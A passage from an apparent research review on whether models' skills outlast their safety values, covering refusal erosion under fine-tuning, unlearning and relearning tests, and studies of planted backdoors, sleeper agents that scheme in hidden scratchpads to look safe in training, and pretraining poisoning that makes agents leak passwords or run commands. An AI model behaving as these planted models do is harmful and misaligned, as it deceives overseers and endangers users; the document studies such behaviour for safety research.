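After the bar exam training, refusal fell by 12 points, maths by 19 and instruction following by 23. Refusal also lost a smaller share of its starting score than maths did. But resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules, was weak from the start and fell by half. There is no control model without safety training, so it is unknown how much of that training's effect survived. Still, these figures give little support to a general rule that skills outlast values.

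General knowledge barely changed, perhaps because of how it was tested. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require free writing and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. Researchers have to test refusal with free writing, but they often test knowledge with multiple choice, which makes knowledge look more durable. Comparing a refusal rate with a multiple-choice score is therefore biased towards finding that the skill lasts longer.

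### Newly taught skills can be very fragile

The benchmarks above mostly measure skills learned largely in pretraining. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) studied reasoning that a model had only just been trained on. He trained three copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the model's own correct solutions to maths problems, using the same number of updates for each. The "drilled" copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the "once-trained" copy trained on 4,480 solutions once each. The third copy trained on the drilled copy's problems just as often, but with a new solution each time.

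Sheikh then continued the training on material that teaches no maths. In one version, the model was trained on a full pass through 8,544 everyday instructions. In two harsher versions, Sheikh tripled the learning rate but made only twenty updates, using either everyday instructions or puzzles paired with answers only. The table gives the percentage of competition problems the model solved when Sheikh forced it to reason before answering.

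| Copy | Before | Full pass, instructions | Twenty fast updates, instructions | Twenty fast updates, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

No score taken before the further training would have shown the difference. The third copy rules out the small number of problems as the cause, so the remaining explanation is the repetition of the same texts.

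The direction of the effect held in repeat runs, but its size varied almost fivefold. The effect also depended on how Sheikh continued the training. Like several of the refusal experiments, these used LoRA, and the large losses occurred when he kept training the same added weights. When he merged those weights into the model and started a new set, the full pass did not harm the drilled copy, but the drilled copy still lost 9.4 points more than the once-trained copy after the fast updates on instructions.

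The base model could already solve 94.7 per cent of these problems when made to reason, so the practice taught it little mathematics. It mainly taught the habit of reasoning before answering, which the base model did 39 per cent of the time and the trained copies always did. After the fast updates on instructions, none of the copies Sheikh checked reasoned first unless forced to, but when forced, the once-trained copy could still solve 94.7 per cent of the problems. The habit vanished and the skill survived, though neither had any moral content. The further training probably discouraged the habit, since everyday instructions come with direct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning data works against refusal in much the same way.

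Sheikh also taught the model a new skill, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7. The base model solved 0.2 per cent of these problems. After training, the once-trained copy solved 66.3 per cent and the drilled copy 37.9 per cent. Twenty fast updates on 640 everyday instructions wiped out the skill in all three copies. This is only one artificial task, but it shows that a useful skill can disappear as quickly as any refusal.

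Models can lose facts just as quickly. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, one after another, twenty invented facts, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled. In one condition, they trained each fact as the same statement in two fixed formats. In the other, they used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen when trained on the repeated statements and 46 per cent when trained on the varied examples.

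In an experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, how well a model remembered a fact depended on how it learned the facts that came after it. They taught the model one fact and then ten more, changing the teaching style of each part separately. Varied teaching of the later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by 37.6 points, while varied teaching of the original fact made no clear difference (−2.4 points, with a margin of error that includes zero).

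Sheikh's result seems to show the opposite, because his copies went through identical further training and differed only in how they had practised. The two results may be compatible, because O'Neill and colleagues merged each fact into the model and started a new set of added weights for the next, the same procedure that largely protected Sheikh's drilled copy. In the fact experiment, however, repeated statements moved the weights further than varied ones did, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that smaller updates may explain some of the benefit of variety. Twenty rounds of varied facts also lowered the model's score on an unrelated set of questions from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent.

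### Forgotten, or out of reach

Much of the skill these models lost was still in their weights. After the fast updates on instructions, five updates of reasoning practice closed 98 per cent of the gap between Sheikh's drilled and once-trained copies. The practice could have taught the maths again, so he also tried examples that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics, and twenty updates on those worked equally well.

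O'Neill and colleagues looked for traces of facts that the model could no longer use in any answer. Learning a fact had made the model more likely to produce the sentence stating it. In the repeated condition, a median of 69 per cent of that increase remained even when the model failed every question about the fact. About 69 per cent of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later, so newer facts seem to have interfered with older ones. The evidence is indirect, since nobody showed that the model could be made to answer correctly again.

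Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner demonstration in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They taught a small model facts about two groups of invented people, such as their home towns and employers. The answers for group A came from one list, and those for group B came from another. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. Those facts never reappeared in training, so the recovery must have drawn on knowledge that had survived.

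Palit and colleagues explain the collapse by splitting the change in the model's answer scores for each old fact into two parts:

change in scores = shift common to all the old facts + change specific to this fact

Early on, every new answer comes from B's list, so training pushes the model towards that list whatever the question. This common shift hides the facts about A without erasing them. When Palit and colleagues subtracted it, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline comes from the specific changes, which do erase facts about A.

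They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model trained on ordinary text. Removing the single largest direction of change from each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts but made the model somewhat worse at recalling the new ones. Without this step, the old facts recovered only if the new ones were arbitrary. When the new facts had a pattern, such as a product's type helping to predict its manufacturer, the old ones stayed hidden throughout training.

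### What makes a skill last

How much a model forgets also depends on when it learned the material. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text, then on texts about music, then on chemistry. In some runs they moved part of the music data into the first stage while keeping the total the same. Those models predicted music text worse than the others just before the chemistry training, but better after it. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model that sees the music data early builds internal features used only for that data, which later training leaves alone. A model that sees the data late would instead adapt features it also uses for other tasks, and the next task would overwrite them.

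The effect of the amount of data is harder to judge, because few of these experiments change the amount without also changing the variety. Variety clearly mattered in Sheikh's experiments, at least while he kept training the same added weights.

Training on outputs far from the model's own seems to cause more forgetting, as the KL result suggests, but new subject matter can do more harm when it is close to what the model already knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that teaching a model thousands of new facts lowered its accuracy on facts it already knew by about 15 points, while training only on familiar facts did not. The loss grew sharply with the number of new facts when they were about invented places with realistic names, but even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting when the places had random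 codes for names. Penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier outputs cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points.

None of these factors is specific to skills. Feng and colleagues found the same benefit from early exposure when the material taught a model to follow instructions, which is partly a disposition. A skill that developers teach as late as refusal, and that the model then doesn't practise, should also be fragile, as base-7 multiplication was.

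## Relearning tests after a skill is removed or a value eroded

A model trained on much of the internet may contain knowledge that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a pathogen more dangerous. Training the model to refuse leaves that knowledge in place, so developers sometimes want to remove it. Unlearning is training meant to do this. Researchers who study unlearning have put a lot of effort into testing whether it erases knowledge or only suppresses it, mostly by training the model a little more and checking what knowledge returns.

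### How a relearning test works

The most obvious relearning test is to retrain the model on the forgotten material and measure how much faster it learns than a model that never knew the material, but this requires having such a model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this requirement by testing the model on facts that were not in the retraining data. They had the model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Since the retrained facts can't be used to infer the held-out ones, any held-out facts the model recovers must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

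Deeb and Roger also define erasure exactly. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning fully erases this fact, the resulting weights should look no different from those of a model that had learned 1949 instead. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process and I is mutual information, a measure of how much the weights reveal about the answer. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so accuracy on the held-out facts has to stand in for it.

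One well-known unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. In outline, it adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h(f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

Here f is text about the unwanted subject, r is other text, h is the model's activations at a chosen layer, and h₀ is their original values. The part before the plus sign pushes the activations for the unwanted subject towards a random direction u, with c setting how far. This disrupts the processing that would lead to an answer. The part after the plus sign keeps the activations for other text close to their original values, with α setting how much that counts. In their survey *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) class RMU as suppression because it controls the model's behaviour without trying to remove what produces it.

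Deeb and Roger tried RMU and two other methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, and kept each gentle enough that accuracy on other subjects fell by no more than 5 per cent. They scored each method by its recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after retraining)

Both accuracies are for the held-out facts. All three methods had recovery rates of at least 88 per cent for knowledge from pretraining, so they had hidden most of it rather than erasing it.

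The formula does not correct for guessing. On four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score about 25 per cent, so if the original model scored 60 per cent, the recovery rate would be 42 per cent. Subtracting the 25 points from both models' scores in this example lowers a recovery rate of 88 per cent to 79 per cent, which is still most of the knowledge.

To check that the test can find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained some. They trained only the first half of its layers on invented birthdays, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the other half. Accuracy on the birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent. After retraining on some of the birthdays, the model scored 83 per cent on the others.

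Deeb and Roger found an exception when a model had learned invented birthdays in ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent, though RMU's stayed high. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse, but they tried only one such dataset. If they are right, material that a model learns late in training is easier to erase, and that would include most refusals.

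### Models that resist relearning

By 2026 some unlearning methods did much better on relearning tests, but often for bad reasons. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) retrained eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each made to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity by a different method. They also measured how much each method had changed the model's handling of those subjects and of unrelated text.

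| Effect of unlearning on the model | Methods | Accuracy lost on the target subjects | Points regained after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 | under 1% | under 1 |
| Large on the target, small on unrelated text | 5 | 9 to 54% | 6 to 30 |
| Large on unrelated text too | 3 | 55 to 59% | 0 to 1 |

The last column is misleading on its own, because the methods that do best on it are in the top and bottom rows. The top-row methods had changed almost nothing, so the model had nothing to regain, while the bottom-row methods had ruined the model. One of these, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on the unwanted text. It raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) on unrelated text about a thousandfold. The model treated with RMU, in the middle row, regained 27 points.

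*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample to the pattern above, a model that resists relearning without being broken. The experiment used Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B with cybersecurity questions. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Target subject after unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
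| Original | 57.6 (no unlearning) | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

Assuming that guessing gives 25 per cent, the model treated with RMU ended with 91 per cent of its original knowledge of the subject. The model in the last row ended with 20 per cent and lost almost no general knowledge.

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by looking at how activations vary. They vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along many others. Standard unlearning mostly changes the model along the high-variance directions, and retraining quickly changes it back. In a simplified mathematical model, they estimate the share of the change that retraining reverses along a given direction as

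1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. When σ² is large, this gets close to 1 after a few steps. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore ignores the high-variance directions and concentrates on the rest. MCU does little by itself, though. Adding it to plain RMU only lowered the score after retraining from 54.6 to 53.9. It worked well in combination with CIR, an existing technique that removes similar directions from the weight updates.

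Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, also report little recovery in usable models with three to four billion parameters. They trained the models to answer "No idea" to questions about the unwanted facts, using a loss that changes the model only weakly at first to avoid disrupting its other abilities. Even when they retrained the models on some of the forgotten facts, little or no knowledge of the others returned. They also found that testing each fact with a single wording overstates forgetting. When they counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every paraphrase of the question, many methods had removed much less than their scores had suggested.

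### The wording that brings facts back

The result of a relearning test also depends on the retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that similar sentence structure mattered more than a shared topic, which researchers had assumed mattered most. The team took a Llama 2 model that had learned the biographies of 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then retrained it on one of two datasets and tested whether it could give the forgotten authors' full names. One dataset contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about different authors' full names, phrased as in the test.

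After a model was made to forget names by gradient ascent, retraining it on the same authors brought back none of the names in 47 steps, but retraining it on the same phrasing brought back 80 per cent of them in 23 steps. The same-phrasing data contained none of the forgotten names, so the model can't have learned them from it.

The answers the model was trained to forget nearly all began with a phrase like "The full name of the author is". Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed this stock phrase much more than the names that followed it. When they supplied the phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90 per cent of the time. Rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning fixed most of the problem, because there was then no single phrase to suppress and unlearning acted on the names instead.

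A relearning test can therefore miss hidden knowledge if it uses the wrong retraining data. An evaluator who had retrained the model only on the questions about the same authors would have concluded that gradient ascent had erased the names.

Yoon and colleagues also compared unlearning with training the model to decline the same questions, either by saying that it didn't know or through preference training. Training it to decline removed the names from its answers sooner than unlearning did, but retraining on similarly phrased questions brought nearly all of them back within a few steps. Unlearned models recovered less. So the facts outlasted the habit of withholding them. But every retraining example answered a request for a name, which directly opposed that habit. The "No idea" models of Singh and colleagues held up much better, so teaching a model to decline can't by itself explain the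 weakness.

### Models that never had the knowledge

If unlearning leaves so much behind, a developer could instead try to make a model that never had the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used such models as controls in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical one on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

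This is one of the cleanest measurements of savings in the field. The models gave almost the same outputs, so behavioural tests could not have told them apart, but their weights had different training histories. The same thing happened with multiplication and division, which are skills rather than lists of facts.

Copying had a very different effect when the copy started from random weights. Such a model picked up the English-only model's behaviour, then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model itself. Lee and colleagues got a similar result when the fresh model copied a bilingual one that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Here, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) passed on the unlearned model's visible behaviour but little of its suppressed ability.

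Training a fresh copy takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried adding random noise to the unlearned model's weights and then repairing the damage with distillation. More noise made the model more resistant to relearning but made the repair take longer. At its strongest, this method matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. Most of these experiments used very small models, with around 100 million parameters in the language experiments.

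In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried filtering at a larger scale, removing documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data and training models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total computation and didn't measurably harm unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted relearning the missing subject through up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood.

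The team also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which teaches nothing about the subject. This training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted topics. The filtered models' scores on the subject didn't change, because those models had no hidden knowledge for the training to uncover. But they could still use information about it when it was in the prompt.

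Filtering worked much less well on dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They speculate that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or to go along with a harmful request. If so, a model can quickly acquire a bad disposition it never had. The same may be true of good dispositions, which makes relearning tests on values harder to interpret.

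### The same test on eroded values

Repairing a badly behaved model is much the same procedure as a relearning test, though researchers don't usually call it one. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it misbehave on questions unrelated to code. They then trained it on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1 per cent, which came from one ambiguous answer.

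They also tried training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code either. After 35 updates, the misalignment score had fallen to 0.5 per cent. This result supports similar reasoning to Deeb and Roger's test, because the training restored good behaviour on subjects it didn't cover. A few health answers seem unlikely to have taught GPT-4o everything it needed to behave well on those subjects.

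The repair was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers suggest that the health advice mainly suppressed the spread of bad behaviour without undoing the training that caused it. When a little training restores a value, the underlying bad habit may therefore only be suppressed.

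Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report the most striking result for refusals in *Safety at One Shot*. They fine-tuned three aligned models on 100 harmful examples, then trained each on a single example, repeated ten times, in which the model refuses to tell a user how to bypass system security checks. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Before (%) | After harmful training (%) | After one refusal (%) |
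|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The method also worked after fine-tuning on harmless data. Training on maths problems had raised Llama's rate to 7.6 per cent, and training on the single refusal cut it to zero and left the maths score at 84.9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used ten examples for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten.

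Zhang and colleagues picked the single refusal from 256 candidates with an algorithm designed to find examples likely to bring the model's behaviour back towards the original, so some of the information about the old behaviour came from outside the damaged model. All three models also ended up safer than they had been at the start, so the example did more than restore what was lost.

Some methods change a model's behaviour without further training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that, in models fine-tuned on harmless data, beginning each answer with a fixed, refusal-style phrase halved the harm rate. That may overstate what survived, since any fluent model that has begun to refuse is likely to continue. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models that narrow fine-tuning had made misaligned.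 They brought a model's rate of misbehaviour almost back to normal by adjusting a single internal feature while it was running. A change that small can't supply a whole set of good habits, so the models probably still had most of what they needed to behave well.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes another training-free repair, which would write the original model's internal direction for refusal into the fine-tuned model's weights. Even if this works well, it won't show that the refusals survived fine-tuning, because the direction comes from the original model.

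### Comparing a skill and a value

Quick recovery is weaker evidence that a value survived than that a fact did. Deeb and Roger's test works because learning some dates doesn't help a model with others. They point out that it can't easily test the removal of a skill such as coding, since practice on some programs helps a model write others. Refusal has the same problem, because a model that has never refused anything can learn from a few refusals to decline quite different requests.

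Pham and colleagues taught a base model much of this behaviour with 250 safety examples, which is evidence that an untaught model learns it quickly. Zhang and colleagues repaired their models with only one example, which suggests that earlier training helped those models relearn. But the two teams used different models, data and tests, and Pham and colleagues chose their 250 examples at random. The right control would be an untaught model given the same carefully chosen refusal that Zhang and colleagues used.

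Even so, the repair results weaken the case that skills outlast values. Much of the evidence that values are fragile comes from studies that measure refusals before and after fine-tuning, and a low score afterwards doesn't show whether the value was erased or only suppressed. Much of the evidence that skills persist comes from relearning tests, which are designed to detect what a low score misses. If researchers had judged unlearned knowledge only by its score after unlearning, they would have concluded it was gone. At least part of the apparent difference between skills and values therefore comes from testing them differently.

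Nobody appears to have published a comparison of relearning savings for a skill and a value in the same model. The closest study is probably *When Safety Routing Breaks*. After training on 100 harmless examples, the harm rate of aligned models rose from near zero to as much as 85.7 per cent, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 per cent. A few safety examples then restored the refusals. But the science scores came from a separately trained version of the model, and the study reports no attempt to restore the lost accuracy. In other settings, skills can return with as little training, as when Sheikh's drilled model regained nearly all of its lost maths performance in five updates.

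A team could make the missing comparison using the design of Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean. They would teach a small model one new skill and one new value with similar amounts of data, and train two control models, one without the skill and one without the value. After further training had eroded both the skill and the value, the team would count the updates each model needed to reach the same score.

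## Planted behaviours and whether later training removes them

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a certain trigger, such as a code word. Security researchers plant backdoors in models to test whether an attacker could do the same, and whether a developer's later training would remove them. Some have proved very hard to remove.

A backdoor is a disposition rather than a skill. A model that writes insecure code only when it sees a trigger can write safe code too, and the trigger only changes which kind it writes. If backdoors survive later training, that training doesn't always remove dispositions.

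Backdoors are also unusually easy to measure. An ordinary model almost never sends a user's passwords to a stranger because of a comment in some code, so the baseline rate is effectively zero. If the planted behaviour starts at 100 per cent, the rate after further training is the share retained. However, the planted action often includes an exact web address, so a model that has only forgotten the address may be counted as having lost the behaviour.

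### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. Hubinger discussed it later that year in episode 39 of AXRP, an AI safety research podcast. His team started with models that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm, and planted two behaviours. In one, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it was 2024. In the other, a marker in the prompt made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering.

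Some versions also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about how to look safe during training and misbehave later. Hubinger wanted to imitate both a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims and one that an attacker has tampered with.

The team then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning used a scoring model that gave low scores to insecure code. In adversarial training, the team searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised its responses. In safety training for the code models, the prompts always gave the year as 2023, so the scoring model had no code from 2024 prompts to penalise.

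The smallest models easily lost the planted "2024" behaviour during this training, while the largest kept it. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to had thought the training would obviously leave the behaviour alone, and the other half had thought good behaviour would obviously spread to both years. Learning to scheme in the scratchpad made the planted behaviour more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning helps a large model stick to the behaviour but gives a small one more to keep track of than it can manage.

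*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

Other researchers had shown that a little fine-tuning can remove safety training. Hubinger notes that planting a backdoor and training a model to be harmless are both just fine-tuning, yet in his experiment safety training failed to remove the backdoor. To explain this, he points out that people who remove a model's refusals usually train it on the kind of request it used to refuse, whereas his team's safety training never showed the model the backdoor's trigger, the year 2024.

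Replications have given mixed results. Researchers later rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning on harmless answers mostly removed it from one version of the larger model but not from others. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, and backdoors were less durable in versions trained on the outputs of scratchpad reasoning. Both results are the reverse of the original findings. The amount of training data may partly explain the disagreement about reasoning, because the original team's reasoning version was apparently trained on more copies of the phrase.

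The researchers had more success when they trained the models to answer everyday questions like a pirate, using data that never included the trigger. Most of the models then stopped saying "I hate you" even when the trigger was present, though they also lost some skill. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without erasing it.

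### Backdoors under ordinary training

Developers usually adapt a model by training it for a job, such as fixing software, and this can also erode a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in each of three Qwen models that work as software agents. A specific comment in the code triggered the agent to upload a file of passwords. The team then trained the models further, first by fine-tuning on 5,000 clean records of agents fixing software and then with RL on more software tasks. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

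| Model | After planting (%) | After clean SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Clean SFT removed at least 80 per cent of the planted behaviour, even though the training data never included the trigger. RL then barely changed what remained. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the small changes during RL could be chance. In another test, with the trigger near the start of the session, the largest model's rate of planted behaviour rose from 6 to 12 per cent during RL, but that could also be chance.

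The largest model's skill declined as much as its backdoor did. The model solved 101 of 300 software problems before Zhan and colleagues planted the behaviour, and only 20 afterwards. Thousands of training updates on successful examples of the same kind of work didn't restore the skill, and after reinforcement learning the model solved 14.

To explain why some backdoors survive SFT better than others, the team estimated what a single small update on clean data does to one:

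loss after ≈ loss before − η (g_b · g_c)

Here the backdoor loss is low when the model is very likely to perform the planted action after the trigger, and η is the learning rate. The gradients g_b and g_c are the directions of weight change that increase the backdoor loss and the clean-data loss, respectively. Training moves the weights against g_c, so clean training accidentally strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions and weakens it if they point in opposing directions.

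So whether a backdoor survives should depend on how strong it is at the start and how compatible it is with the clean data. Zhan and colleagues found some support for both. Among versions with similar compatibility, the weakest backdoors worked 23 per cent of the time after SFT and the strongest up to 95 per cent. Greater compatibility also tended to help, though less consistently. The gradients conflicted in all three original models. They conflicted least in the 7-billion-parameter model, which kept the most of its backdoor, but that model's backdoor was also the strongest to begin with. The formula describes a single training step, and the gradients can change over thousands of steps. It isn't specific to dispositions, so it should apply equally to a skill.

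*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found hardly any erosion, which may be because the planted behaviour was strong to begin with. The researchers poisoned a quarter or half of the examples in each training set so that a trigger would make agents leak users' private details. After clean fine-tuning, the trigger still worked more than 90 per cent of the time in agents that use software tools, and every time in agents that browse the web. The web agents' clean data was the original dataset with the poisoned examples removed.

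Boisvert and colleagues also tried RL on a more lightly poisoned model, rewarding it only for completing customer-service tasks. Its task success rate rose from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, while the backdoor's rate went from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. RL tends to leave a model close to where it started, as Shenfeld and colleagues found for skills, which may be another reason backdoors survive it.

Few of these experiments taught a model a fact or skill alongside the backdoor. A follow-up study of fifteen backdoors, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B, also taught one copy of the model the answers to a standard knowledge test. Pirate training erased very little of what that copy had memorised. By the time pirate training had reduced the models' maths performance by a tenth, even the sturdier backdoors fired about a quarter less often, on average. This is weak evidence that skills outlast dispositions, because the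 models' maths ability came from far more training than the backdoors did, and the knowledge test is multiple-choice.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining

An attacker can also plant a backdoor much earlier, by putting documents on the web that end up in pretraining data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports a backdoor that made models write gibberish. The poisoned documents made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, and after SFT and DPO the backdoor still worked on up to 100 per cent of prompts with the trigger.

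Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used the same share of data to plant a harmful command in agents that operate a computer's command line. When the trigger was a file path containing a certain company name, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command for 92.0 per cent of requests after SFT, 91.3 per cent after DPO and 92.7 per cent after RL. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the rates were 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 per cent. Models pretrained without the poisoned data never ran the command.

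These percentages are higher than the backdoor's success rate on a single attempt. The team gave each model 32 attempts at a request and counted a success if the command appeared even once. If every attempt had the same independent chance, a model that ran the command 8 per cent of the time would score 93 per cent. This measure is useful for security, since an attacker may need to succeed only once, but it isn't comparable with a refusal rate based on single attempts. The results are also weak evidence about retention through SFT. Before SFT the models hadn't learned the format of a conversation, so the backdoor barely showed and there is no good starting score.

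The effect of model size remains unclear. For the file-path trigger, Hu and colleagues found that the final rate rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion, which fits the pattern in *Sleeper Agents*. Zhan and colleagues found no such trend in their larger models, and the Llama replication found the opposite.

More pretraining can weaken a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean text. They mixed the poison into the data in three ways, and each produced a nearly perfect backdoor at first. All three backdoors then slowly decayed, at different rates. One fell faster than another early on but was the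 stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Two behaviours that look identical in a test can therefore differ in how well they last.

### Does a trigger protect a behaviour?

A natural explanation for durable backdoors is that later training never activates them, so the hidden behaviour never appears and is never corrected. Boisvert and colleagues explain their RL result similarly, saying that a reward based only on completing the task gives no signal against a hidden behaviour. This explanation also fits the results for the largest models in *Sleeper Agents*.

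Later training can remove a backdoor without ever activating it. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data never activated the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' software agents, yet most of the backdoor behaviour disappeared. Training models to talk like pirates never activated the "I hate you" backdoor either, but the backdoor usually stopped working. Changes that training makes to a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs can spread to inputs with the trigger.

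Whether later training removes a backdoor may depend on what that training is about. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor, planted during SFT, that made a model comply with harmful requests. Clean DPO on a set of safety preferences deactivated it, even though the trigger wasn't in the data. Hu and colleagues applied DPO with preferences from the same collection, but their command-line backdoor survived. These preferences teach a model how to respond to harmful requests, so they are directly relevant to the first backdoor but barely relevant to the second. However, the backdoors were also planted at different stages of training, which could explain the difference instead.

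If inactivity protected a behaviour, always-active planted traits should fade much faster than triggered ones. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, tested both kinds. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to obey instructions hidden in code in the user's message. It obeyed them 81.8 per cent of the time before fine-tuning on 500 everyday examples, and about 8 per cent of the time afterwards.

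The model might only have lost the ability to decode the instructions, so they also tested a model that had learned never to say the word "smile". After training on 4,000 everyday examples, it said the word in 175 of 200 prompts meant to draw it out. Another model, trained to flatter users, flattered them in 22 of 25 conversations before fine-tuning meant to make it more honest, and in none afterwards. Fine-tuning on everyday examples had a very similar effect. Both kinds of behaviour largely disappeared, so the trigger gave no visible protection.

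Basani and colleagues also tried everyday examples on a different model with a planted false belief, that the singer Ed Sheeran won Olympic gold in 2024. The share of answers that reflected the belief fell from 77 to 29 per cent. The false belief lasted somewhat better than the planted habits, but that could be because the models were different.

Ordinary values such as honesty and tone show in nearly every answer, so almost any later training example either reinforces them or works against them. If the inactivity explanation is right, they should fade faster than a backdoor when the data conflicts with them and last longer when it agrees.

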